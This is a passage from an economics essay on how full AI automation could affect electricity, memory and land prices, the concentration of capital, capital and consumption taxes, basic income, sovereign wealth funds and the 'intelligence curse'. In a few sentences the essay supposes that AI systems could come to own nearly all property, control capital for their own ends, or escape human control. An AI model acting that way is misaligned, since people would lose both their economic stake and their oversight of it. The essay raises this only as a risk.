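The scarce case requires someone to bid up land and energy prices, which AI firms could do. R Street Institute's *Anatomy of a Pennsylvania Electricity Bill* (2026) describes a household that used 983 kilowatt-hours in a month and paid $242, or about 25 cents each. Suppose an AI agent uses one kilowatt-hour to do work worth $3, and chips and other non-electricity costs come to $1. Its owner profits at any electricity price below $2. If there are enough such agents to use all the available power, the price rises to $2 per kilowatt-hour and the household's bill to $1,966. Power then goes to whoever can pay that price, even if the family needs heating much more than the firm needs another report.

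The same thing could happen to food, because landowners could use their land to power computers instead of growing crops, as Barnett pointed out in his essay for Epoch AI. Suppose a hectare of wheat yields 5 tonnes and earns its owner $500 a year, while solar panels for a data centre would earn $10,000. If AI firms wanted every hectare, each hectare of wheat would have to earn another $9,500 to match that, or $1,900 a tonne. A loaf made from half a kilo of wheat would cost 95 cents more. Most people on today's American wages could afford that, but the baker who earns $10 a day and owes $40 in rent could not.

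Being able to pay more is not enough to drive others out of the market. In both examples, AI firms also want the entire supply, and nobody can add to it. If a new power station can sell electricity at 10 cents, competition between power companies will keep the price near 10 cents, however much the agents could pay. If solar developers need only a small share of farmland, they can outbid farmers for any field without making bread expensive.

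### Electricity bills since 2025

PJM Interconnection runs the wholesale electricity market for 13 American states and the District of Columbia. It also buys capacity, which is a commitment from power stations to be available when demand peaks, and households pay for this through their bills. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), the price of one megawatt of capacity for one day rose from $28.92 to $269.92 in one auction and has been at least $325 in the three auctions since.

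The first jump in the capacity price raised household bills in New Jersey by 17 to 20% in June 2025. *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Garimella, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributed 63% of that jump to data centres. Few of the new data centres are in New Jersey, but one in Virginia can raise New Jersey bills because the states share a market. Households are also paying for data centres that do not exist yet. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that these accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that data centres added to the cost of one auction.

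Data centres explain only part of the increase. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts the total wholesale cost of power at $114.50 a megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Without the data centres' effect on capacity charges, it would have been $103.40, so that effect explains at most 29% of the rise. Utility Dive notes that this figure excludes anything data centres added to the price of the electricity itself or to transmission costs. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) also attributes the increase to volatile gas prices and spending on local grids. Just over half of the charges on the Pennsylvania bill are set by regulators rather than markets.

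Data centres may have lowered electricity bills before 2025. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimated that doubling a state's data-centre capacity cut household electricity prices by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024. A grid has large fixed costs, and a big new customer helps to pay them. Because data centres may choose states where power is already cheap, the researchers used a 1947 plan for the interstate highways to isolate their effect on prices. Fibre-optic cables, which attract data centres, tend to follow those roads, and the plan should not otherwise affect electricity prices.

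The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.4% to 12.1%, and comparing states could miss costs that spread across a shared market. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities. But Garimella's comparison of 22,834 ZIP codes also found almost no local effect up to 2024.

Spare capacity could explain why the evidence changed. A new customer shares the cost of a grid's power stations and lines while there is capacity to spare, but raises the price for everyone once capacity runs short. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result.

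*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen in Texas if companies completed all 371 data-centre projects announced for 2030. Household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in the peak season, or about $16 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. This increase and the one in New Jersey are far smaller than the eightfold rise in the example. AI firms have made power more expensive for households, but not unaffordable.

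### Memory chips for phones and laptops

Memory chips are a clearer case of outbidding. AI data centres use a stacked type called high-bandwidth memory. A gigabyte of it takes about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, according to *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026). Manufacturers earn more from the stacked type, so they have switched production to it.

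TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reported that revenue from DRAM, the main kind of working memory, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%. The average price must have risen about 4.5-fold, though some of that reflects a shift to more expensive chips. Ordinary memory has become much more expensive too. *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026) describes a Hong Kong shopkeeper who used to sell 16 gigabytes for HK$300 to HK$400 and now charges HK$1,500.

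IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* forecasts an average smartphone price of $581 in 2026, up 27.6% in a year. This overstates the increase for any particular phone, because manufacturers are dropping their cheapest models. But people who can afford only those models are worse off than the average suggests, because they are losing access to smartphones altogether, as the outbidding argument predicts. Manufacturers shipped 173 million phones costing less than $100 in 2025, and shipments in that segment were down almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026.

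Companies can make more memory chips, so prices should fall again when supply catches up, but that could take years. *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI orders absorb about half of all memory capacity and that IDC expects no relief until late 2028. Rojas cites a Deloitte forecast that significant new factories will not open until 2029 or 2030. Even a good that machines can make from common materials can therefore stay scarce for years if demand grows faster than companies can build factories.

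### How far supply can grow

The best reply to the outbidding argument is that high prices encourage companies to build. Watten and colleagues note that American demand for electricity grew in the second half of the twentieth century while its inflation-adjusted price fell. In the Texas model, letting companies build gas plants beside the data centres cuts the increase in household costs from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. But according to Garimella, a new power station takes six to seven years to build and a data centre only two to three. Superintelligent systems with robots could presumably build both faster, though slow permits might still delay the power station.

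AI could also help people find minerals and design better reactors or solar panels. The Earth receives more than 8,000 times as much energy from the sun as people use, but if energy use doubled every five years, roughly the recent pace of American data centres, it would match that supply in about 65 years. Solar panels would compete with farms for land long before then. More efficient AI might not help households, because a firm that gets more valuable work out of each kilowatt-hour can pay more for electricity.

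Land could become unaffordable for people whose incomes don't grow with the economy, even if natural resources continue to take only a small part of total income, as they do today. If land rents stayed at 5% of all income while the economy grew a hundredfold, they would also grow a hundredfold. A household that now pays $7,000 a year for its land would have to pay $700,000 to keep the same plot.

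Governments can reserve land for homes and farms and make data centres pay for the power stations they need, instead of leaving land and power to the highest bidder. Monitoring Analytics wants data centres to buy their capacity in a separate auction so that households do not bear the cost. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought minimum bills or long-term contracts from large new customers. Both measures protect other customers if the expected demand never appears.

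This protection becomes more expensive as AI firms find more valuable uses for the same resources. If those firms would pay $2 for a kilowatt-hour, a rule that kept the Pennsylvania household's price at 25 cents would cost the power company about $1,720 a month in lost revenue. Both the power company and the AI firms would have a strong reason to lobby against the rule.

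## Living from capital instead of wages

When AI firms bid up the price of electricity or land, the extra money goes to the owners. A family with shares in power stations and data centres would pay more for heating, but its dividends might rise by much more. People who cannot sell their work could therefore still live well on income from what they own, like the baker whose shares in automatic lines paid $150 a day. At an annual return of 5%, those shares would have to be worth about $1.1 million.

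### How much capital it takes to live on

Capital would probably earn more under full automation than it does now, because a new machine would no longer need a worker to operate it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay about who would own such an economy, predicts interest rates many times higher than 5%. The table shows a year's income at 5% and at 20%:

| Capital | Income at 5% | Income at 20% |
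|---|---|---|
| $12,600 | $630 | $2,520 |
| $40,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| $200,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| $800,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| $3.6 million | $180,000 | $720,000 |

The top row is the median stock holding in the bottom half of American families in 2022, from *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026). The second row is a guess at the savings and investments of a household in the middle. The bottom row is the median net worth of the richest tenth of families in 2025, from *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (ABC News, 2026).

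If a decent living costs $40,000 a year, the median household can't live on its capital even at a 20% annual return. If full automation cut its cost of living to $21,800, as in the example where land and energy stayed plentiful, it would need $109,000 in capital at that return.

The right-hand column is also too optimistic for investments people already own. A share that pays a steady $5 a year is worth $100 when other investments earn 5%. If new investments earn 20%, its price falls to $25, and the owner still receives $5 a year. Existing owners gain only if their companies pay higher dividends. Trammell and Patel expect this for stocks as a whole, even though share prices may fall.

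### Who owns the capital now

The richest 1% of American households hold 32.5% of household wealth, the highest share in Federal Reserve records going back to 1989, and the poorest half hold 2.3% (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, 2026). The top 0.1% alone hold 15%, according to Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr's speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026). About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

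The United States is more unequal than other rich countries, but Trammell and Patel point out that wealth has been much more concentrated than income in every country and period on record.

Company shares matter most here, because firms would earn much of the income in an automated economy. They are even more concentrated than other wealth. Trammell and Patel give this breakdown of the publicly traded stock that American households owned in 2023:

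| Households, by wealth | Share of stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

Suppose all income came from shares, these proportions stayed the same, and the average household received $1 million a year. Households in the poorest half would average $20,000, and those in the richest 1% would average $54 million. Enough growth could therefore turn even a small stake into a living. But *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) reports that 44% of American families owned no stock in 2025, even through a fund or retirement account, so they would receive no dividends however much the economy grew. Among the 19% who held shares directly, the median holding was $30,000, but a few very large portfolios raised the average to $524,300.

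Homes and retirement savings are more widely held. In 2022, 66.1% of families owned their home, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The Motley Fool cites a 2025 Federal Reserve survey in which 61% of adults had a retirement savings account. Young people have the least wealth. The net worth of families headed by someone over 75 rose by 37% in three years while the youngest families' wealth fell, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. A sudden loss of wages would hit people in their twenties before they had saved much.

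### Why saving by the rich used to raise wages

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, unless governments redistribute wealth or something like a major war destroys it. He wrote that the rich save a larger share of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because capital needed workers, so extra capital was worth less without more workers to use it. They compare capital owners to people who own the oases in a desert. Suppose each owner sells 100 barrels of water a day at $5 a barrel. If they all dig second wells and the price falls to $2, each sells twice as much but earns $400 instead of $500, while everyone who drinks water benefits from the lower price.

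When the rich built more factories, each factory earned less and workers became more valuable. Capital's share of income in rich countries mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 77 studies that found capital does not easily replace labour in the United States.

Full automation removes this check on inequality because machines remain useful as they multiply, so their owners' share of income rises towards 100%. Automation can also increase inequality much earlier, though less severely. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) models how it does so by raising the return on wealth as well as by changing wages.

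Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75, which is higher than the record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. The coefficient for stock ownership alone is probably well over 0.9, so Trammell and Patel think income inequality could rise much further, to 0.95 for example.

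### A family that saves and a family that spends

Inequality would settle at that level if everyone saved the same proportion of their income, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate. If people differ in how much they save, it keeps growing. Suppose two families each start with $200,000 and live only on the returns. One saves 20% of them and the other 80%:

| | Return of 5% | Return of 20% |
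|---|---|---|
| Saves 20%: wealth after 30 years | $270,000 | $649,000 |
| Saves 80%: wealth after 30 years | $649,000 | $17.2 million |
| Ratio | 2.4 | 26 |

After 30 years, the patient family is a little over twice as rich as the other at a 5% return, and 26 times as rich at a 20% return. At 20%, it starts by spending $8,000 a year while the other spends $32,000, but after about 13 years it spends more than the other.

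If capital returned 20% a year, a family with $2 million could save 80% of that return and still spend $80,000. A family with $200,000 that saved the same share would have only $8,000 to spend, which few families could live on. The families best able to save are therefore those that are already rich. In the past, a poor family could catch up by working hard or having a talented child, but neither would help much if nobody would pay for the work.

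Trammell and Patel advise people who want to catch up anyway to take unusually large risks, preferably in private AI companies, although most would go bust. That might make sense for someone who wants a larger share of the world's wealth, but it would be reckless for a family that needs its savings to pay for food.

### Returns that small savers cannot get

Differences in returns widen the gap further. If two families start with equal wealth and save half their returns for 30 years, the one earning 20% ends up with twice as much as the one earning 15%. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. Piketty attributed this to large funds' ability to hire better managers and choose from more investments.

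If everyone had equally good AI advisers, large investors might lose the advantage of better advice, but they would probably keep their better access to private companies. Young companies often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, and until then only founders, early employees and large private investors can own them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. One reason is that more of a company's value now lies in technology it keeps secret. Large investors can examine that technology before buying, but the public has to guess what it is worth and so offers less for the shares.

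Extreme inequality could make it even harder for ordinary people to buy shares in companies. Companies pay to list on the stock market because listing gives them access to many people's savings. Trammell and Patel write that if a few investors owned nearly everything, not many firms would pay that cost "to get access to everyone else's nickels".

Small savers get some of these gains indirectly. Microsoft, whose shares anyone can buy, owns part of OpenAI, and banks lend depositors' money to private firms, though depositors receive little of the return. AI could also make secret technology easier to value, or many small investments cheaper to combine into a large one. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments could help by letting some banks invest deposits more freely and by making it easier for fast-growing firms to go public. They doubt the gap would ever close completely.

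### Children and countries without capital

Today most people start adult life with little wealth and build it from their wages. If wages disappeared, what a child owned would depend on how much the parents had and how much they passed on. Parents might have to hand over money decades earlier than they do now. If people also lived much longer, some could spend most of their lives waiting for an inheritance.

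A family that spent its capital might never recover it. Heirs have often squandered fortunes, which has limited how long family wealth lasts. Rich parents can prevent this with trusts that pay their descendants an income but do not let them spend the capital. Trammell and Patel expect such trusts to become more common and to own more of the economy. They also raise the idea of limiting how fast people with little capital can spend, so that they don't use up what they and their children have to live on.

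Poor countries face a similar problem. For about 75 years they have grown faster on average than rich ones, because they had many workers who became far more productive with imported equipment and know-how. A clothing company might build a factory in a poor country because wages are low there, but it would not have that reason if robots did the work. Incomes per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital each country had at the start.

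Natural resources would help only some countries. The Gulf states attract data centres because they have oil. But only around 5% of the world's income goes to owners of natural resources, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

### Whether labour's share would really fall to zero

Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but argues that the share could just as well stop at 70 or 80% as reach 100%.

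His argument depends on the return investors need. They want perhaps 3 to 5% a year for waiting, plus enough to cover what their machines lose in value. AI hardware might lose 30% a year, mostly because better models make it obsolete, so a new machine would have to earn about 33% a year to be worth building. For capital to outgrow labour without limit, machines have to keep earning that much however many already exist. If returns fall below that level, perhaps because land runs short, capital stops accumulating and workers keep some share of income. The rapid progress that lets machines replace people also raises the required return, because it makes existing machines lose value faster.

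Mowshowitz replies that it makes little sense to ask how easily capital replaces labour once it has done so. That is true of the endpoint, but Albrecht is mostly concerned with the decades before it, when people still do some of the work.

Even if he is right, many people would need capital, because a few people with rare skills might earn most of the income that still goes to labour.

### Who would pay a tax on capital

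Trammell and Patel conclude that only a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, could prevent extreme inequality. They would tax large inheritances most heavily and subsidize small ones. Taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing people's capital while they are alive, because people seem to care less about leaving money to their heirs than about spending it themselves, and around half of what they leave is money they did not live long enough to use.

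The tax would have to be worldwide because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves existing capital in place but puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5%, the other country will have twice as much after about a decade. If capital earns 100%, this takes a year. A factory that needs no workers could also go almost anywhere, possibly even to international waters or space. Governments can punish small tax havens now, but a haven that attracted enough self-building factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

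Albrecht's objection would remain even if every country agreed, because savers can also avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it. If they invest only when they can keep a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax means an investment has to earn 10%. In a Cobb–Douglas economy where capital receives 40% of income and nothing wears out, the stock of equipment would eventually shrink by two thirds and wages would fall by 37%. Workers would end up 16% poorer even if they received all the tax revenue.

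This is a good argument against heavy taxes on capital while most people still live on wages. It is much weaker at the end of the transition, because someone who earns nothing has no wage to lose and would gain from the payment. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, but think it would still be worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality.

Other taxes avoid some of the harm. Owners cannot move land abroad, so taxing it drives nothing away, but a tax on natural resources could raise at most the roughly 5% of income that comes from them. The economist Tom Holden favours a tax on consumption. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everybody, would not discourage saving, but it would still let the ownership of capital become ever more concentrated.

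How much of this is necessary depends on the aim. Mowshowitz argues that a very small tax would keep everyone comfortable in such a rich economy, and he does not consider inequality a problem in itself. He gives more weight to the concern that great wealth turns into political power. A small tax could pay for a decent living but would do little to prevent that.

### Whether people would still own the capital

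Both sides of the tax debate assume that people own the capital, an assumption Mowshowitz considers more important than anything else in the essay. If AI systems can own property, those that invest best will earn the highest returns and could eventually own nearly everything without breaking any law. If they can't, people still have to make sensible decisions about investments they no longer understand, with advice from systems far smarter than they are. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds it odd to imagine that AI that capable would still be subject to human control and today's property law.

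One reader of *Capital in the 22nd Century* described how people could gradually lose their share. Rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and AI systems would know about them first. An investor who owned every American railway in 1900 would have owned none of the car industry that came later. A modern fund would add car makers to its portfolio, but only after they had gone public, when their price already reflected much of their success.

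### What an index fund, a pension or a home protects against

An index fund holds a small part of every company on a list, such as the 500 largest on the American stock market. For people who fear for their wages, funds and homes work like insurance, but each covers only some of the risks:

| | Protects against | Does not protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Index fund | Falling wages, if listed companies earn the profits | Profits that stay in private firms, or a fall in share prices when the owner has to sell |
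| Pension that pays a fixed sum | Bad investments and a long life, as long as the fund can pay | Rising rents and energy prices |
| Home without a mortgage | Rising rents | The cost of food, energy and property tax |

The owner of an index fund doesn't have to guess which companies will win. Someone who can live on the dividends can also ignore the share price, but someone with a small fund has to sell shares every year, and more of them after a fall, to pay the same bills. Stocks made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), so a reversal of the AI boom would hurt many people who had bought shares for safety.

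Pensions help most those who have already earned them. A 60-year-old with 35 years of contributions who lost her job to AI could retire a few years early and live much as she had planned. Her 22-year-old grandson faces the same risk of losing his wages but has no pension savings.

Many families with little wealth hold most of it in their home. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. But Trammell and Patel point out that a cheap house does almost nothing to produce computers, robots or energy, so its owner should not expect to share in the boom. Most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people, not from scarce land. The price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If robots could put up a better building for a tenth of the price, the old one would lose much of its resale value.

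The family could still live in its home and would not depend on a landlord, but it would need money for everything else. In the example where land and energy stay plentiful, a household with no housing costs would still spend about $14,100 a year. To earn that from investments, it would need $282,000 at an annual return of 5%, or $70,500 at 20%.

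## Living from public payments and keeping the power to claim them

A family without investments would need someone else to provide that $14,100 a year, most likely the state. The state could easily afford this in a much richer economy. It is harder to say whether it would keep paying people who no longer worked, paid much tax or served as soldiers.

### What a basic income would cost

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone. The United States has about 270 million adults and produces about $32 trillion a year, so paying each adult $20,000 a year would cost $5.4 trillion, or 17% of output. American taxes of all kinds already raise about 25% of output. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate that raising that 25% through a single tax would take 31% of all personal income or a 37.5% tax on consumption. A basic income would require revenue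 beyond that 25%, except where it replaced existing benefits.

The table shows the extra tax rate, using their figures for the size of each tax base. It assumes that wages make up half of output today and 5% once output has grown tenfold:

| | Today | Output ×10, payment still $20,000 | Output ×10, payment $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $5.4 trillion | $5.4 trillion | $54 trillion |
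| Share of output | 17% | 1.7% | 17% |
| Tax on all personal income | 21% | 2.1% | 21% |
| Tax on consumption | 25% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Tax on wages alone | 34% | 34% | 338% |

Growth makes a fixed payment very cheap relative to output. If land and energy became scarce, the household that rents its home would need $69,300 a year, and paying that to every couple would take only 3% of the larger output. But if rents rose as fast as the economy, tenants would need an amount closer to the one in the right-hand column, which never falls as a share of output.

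The bottom row shows the risk for governments that depend on taxing wages. Income and payroll taxes bring in about 84% of American federal revenue, and much of that comes from pay. Raising the tax rate can make up for a falling wage share only for a while. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is s/(1 + εs), where s is the labour share and ε measures how much people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 40% of output when wages are half of output, but 4.9% when wages are 5% of output, and raising that 4.9% would require a tax rate of 98%.

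Supporting displaced workers may be hardest before AI has made the economy rich. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models a transition in which AI replaces some workers while others, such as the engineers who build it, earn more. Keeping the displaced workers at their old level of consumption requires a tax on the better-paid that rises at first, then falls as a fixed sum becomes a smaller share of their growing incomes. Giving everyone an equal share of the gains requires a tax that keeps rising. If a single company controls AI, its profits are at first too small for a tax on them alone to compensate everyone it displaces.

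A negative income tax would lower the cost in those years by paying only people with low incomes. With a guarantee of $20,000 that shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned, someone with no income receives the full amount, someone who earns $20,000 receives $10,000, and anyone who earns $40,000 or more receives nothing. If most people's earnings disappeared, the negative income tax would become very similar to a basic income without any new law.

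### Taxing spending, AI use and capital

Korinek and Lockwood expect a tax on consumption to replace the tax on wages as the main source of revenue. It reaches money from any source once people spend it, without discouraging saving, and can redistribute a great deal if everyone receives an equal share of the proceeds. Suppose an economy has two people, an owner whose capital provides $1 million of goods a year, all of which get consumed, and a neighbour who owns nothing:

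| Tax on consumption | The owner consumes | The neighbour consumes |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 25% | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| 900% | $550,000 | $450,000 |

At such high tax rates, people would smuggle, cheat or make things at home. For example, nobody would pay tax on vegetables grown by a household robot. Korinek and Lockwood therefore allow some taxation of the return on capital as a second-best measure.

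A tax on AI use can also act as a consumption tax. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on each sale of a model's output (tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write). Korinek and Lockwood would charge it only to final customers, so a family would pay it on an AI tutor, but a bakery would not pay it on the AI that runs its ovens, because that would discourage a cheaper way of making bread. For the same reason, they would mostly keep taxes on chips and robots for a later stage.

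That later stage arrives if very little of what AI produces goes to human consumption. Owners who already have everything they want might reinvest nearly all their income, or AI systems might control the capital and use it for their own ends. A consumption tax would then raise little revenue, so the government would have to take part of the capital each year. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a tree that is still growing.

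Suppose $100 of capital would grow by 20% a year untaxed. A 15% annual levy raises $18 in the first year, and a 4% levy raises $4.80. But the capital then grows by only 2% a year under the 15% levy, compared with 15% under the 4% levy. After 11 years the 4% levy raises more revenue per year, and after 30 years it raises ten times as much. In the simplest model, the best levy rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually estimated at about 4% a year. Another standard assumption about people's preferences increases the best levy rate to about 11%.

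These rates are surprisingly modest, but the model assumes that whoever controls all the capital in the economy will pay the tax when the government asks.

### Alaska's dividend and Norway's fund

A government can also own capital itself. Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) describes the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has saved part of the state's oil revenue since 1976 and now holds $91 billion, or about $123,000 per resident. The state can draw about 5% a year, roughly $6,100 per person, but it paid a dividend of $1,000 in 2025. Most of the rest went into the state budget.

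Alaska's yearly dividend to residents is not guaranteed. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of it. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that lawmakers must approve the dividend every year, like other spending. Although the payment was very popular with voters, they lost part of it to schools, roads and a budget deficit.

Norway's fund is far larger, at about $2 trillion for 5.6 million people, but it pays no dividend. The government spends the money through its ordinary budget and aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return, which it estimates at 3% a year after inflation. That comes to roughly $10,700 per person a year, which Norwegians receive as hospitals, pensions and lower taxes. The fund invests only abroad, so its income does not depend on Norwegian companies.

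An American fund on this scale would need about $120 trillion, more than the whole American stock market was worth in 2025. Paying every adult $20,000 from a 4% return would take $135 trillion. But if the value of the fund's shares grew in line with output, buying $13.5 trillion of them today would be enough once output had grown tenfold. Korinek and Lockwood point out that buying early is also a form of insurance, because the shares would pay most if wages and wage-tax revenue collapsed. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares would pay little, but people would still have their jobs.

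Universal basic capital would give such shares directly to individuals. A legislature can cut a dividend more easily than it can confiscate millions of personal accounts. But a 19-year-old can sell her shares to buy a car, which a fund can prevent.

The state could instead own the compute and give every adult, say, eight AI-hours a day to use or rent out. Renting out all of them would bring in $2,920 a year at $1 an hour, but only $292 at 10 cents. Cheaper compute would lower this income just as it lowers wages, although people who used the hours themselves would lose nothing. If the companies that use compute keep the profits, shares in them are a better source of income. But public data centres protect people better if a few companies can deny them access to compute.

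### What governments and AI companies proposed in 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in mid-2026 to create what his office calls a $7 trillion AI sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund run by the government for its citizens. At a 4% return, it could pay each American adult about $1,000 a year, about the same as Alaska's dividend in 2025. Fortune reports that about seven in ten Americans in a June survey said AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to such a fund. Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have begun planning or creating AI-focused funds. But a fund that invests in AI doesn't have to pay citizens anything, and some governments want one mainly to build a domestic industry.

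The companies have also offered to pay more. Besides its public wealth fund, OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on corporate income and large capital gains, and perhaps on lasting profits from AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced a policy framework for job displacement that the company intends to back with substantial money. The year before, he had said that the answer would involve taxes on people like him.

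*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), from Google DeepMind's new institute, assesses eleven policies on how far each would protect people's welfare, whether governments could carry it out and whether it would hold up in different scenarios. It also considers each policy's effect on people's agency and democratic power, which cost estimates leave out. Two schemes might each pay people $20,000 a year, one through shares they own and the other as a benefit, but only the shareholders could vote at company meetings.

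A related Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, used a group of AI agents to evaluate 24 measures. It recommends starting with a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy, as the choice governments would regret least if their forecasts proved wrong. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), who examined scenarios for US federal debt, also favour policies that would work in many possible futures.

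*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* rejects the companies' offers as a basis for a lasting settlement. It argues that people affected by a change usually have to force concessions from the powerful, and that the public has not yet decided what it wants. These are good reasons not to rely on voluntary promises, but they matter less for a tax or share transfer that becomes law, since Congress can pass either one regardless of why the companies suggested it.

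### Countries without an AI industry

Most governments have no large AI company to tax. In the keynote where he listed the jobs that might remain, Korinek called the distribution of income between countries the most severe part of the problem.

These countries can still tax what their own people buy, including AI services run from data centres on another continent. But a tax on AI services would raise very little in a poor country. If each person spent $100 a year on foreign AI services, a 20% tax would bring in $20 a head.

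Norway's example is more promising in one respect. Its fund draws its income from foreign companies, which shows that a country can own part of the AI industry without hosting it. But Norway bought its shares with oil money. A country that relies on clothing factories and call centres would have to pay for shares from wages, before those jobs disappeared. It would also depend on foreign governments to respect its ownership.

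A country that could not fund these payments itself would need gifts from others. Paying $2,000 a year to six billion people would cost $12 trillion, about 10% of what the world produces now, or 1% of output ten times as large. Rich donor countries earn a little over half of the world's income, so even after tenfold growth the payments would take nearly 2% of theirs. That is more than five times the share they gave in aid in 2024, about a third of 1%. The recipients could not vote in the countries that paid, so a Bangladeshi who lost the payments could not try to vote out the government that ended them, as an American who lost her basic income could.

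### The intelligence curse

Governments might have less reason to listen even to people who can vote. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, sets out this worry. Governments build schools and hospitals partly because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. Suppose a child's schooling costs $200,000 and she later pays $500,000 in tax on her wages. Even a ruler who cared only about revenue would fund her schooling. If nobody would ever hire her, the same ruler would do better to spend the $200,000 on a data centre.

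The name comes from the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up with worse governments because their rulers can rely on resource revenue instead of taxing the population. In an earlier essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine warned that labour-replacing AI would give the powerful less incentive to care about people. He also doubted the standard answer, that governments will simply adopt a basic income.

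Economic history gives the idea some support. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, notes that land was the scarce resource before industrialisation, and that in purely economic terms one worker more or less hardly mattered. Industrialisation then made labour scarce, and output and wages in advanced countries grew about 20-fold. Mass schooling and the vote for ordinary people mostly came during this period. That fits the argument, though richer and better-educated people might have won the vote for other reasons.

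### What oil states show

Political scientists have argued about oil's effect on democracy for a quarter of a century. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. It also found some evidence that their governments taxed people lightly, bought support, and spent more on security forces.

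Comparing countries can mislead, because something other than oil might explain the Middle East's lack of democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income rose. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm to democracy began only in the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil and started to receive most of the income. If they are right, the harm depends on who receives the income, and a state that owned all the AI companies might be more dangerous to its citizens than one that taxed many private owners.

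Norway and the Gulf monarchies show how different the outcomes can be:

| | Norway | Kuwait and Qatar |
|---|---|---|
| Government when the oil money arrived | An established democracy | Ruling families |
| Citizens' share of the wealth | Public services and a savings fund | Free services, subsidies and many public jobs |
| Income tax on citizens' wages | Yes, and fairly high | None |
| Who does most private-sector work | Citizens | Foreign workers |
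| Can voters replace the government? | Yes | No |

Norway had universal suffrage by 1913 and discovered oil in 1969. Its democratic institutions survived, so large unearned revenue does not inevitably corrupt a state. But Norwegians still work, strike and pay heavy taxes, and their government could not run the country without them. We therefore can't infer from Norway whether democracy could survive if the population had no economic value.

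The Gulf states come closer to that condition, because foreigners do most of the private-sector work and the state needs little tax from its citizens. They contradict the simplest version of the resource curse, because their rulers have spent generously on citizens' health, education and housing for decades. But citizens mostly lack the power to demand this spending. Kuwait had the most independent parliament in the region until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, though the payments to citizens continued.

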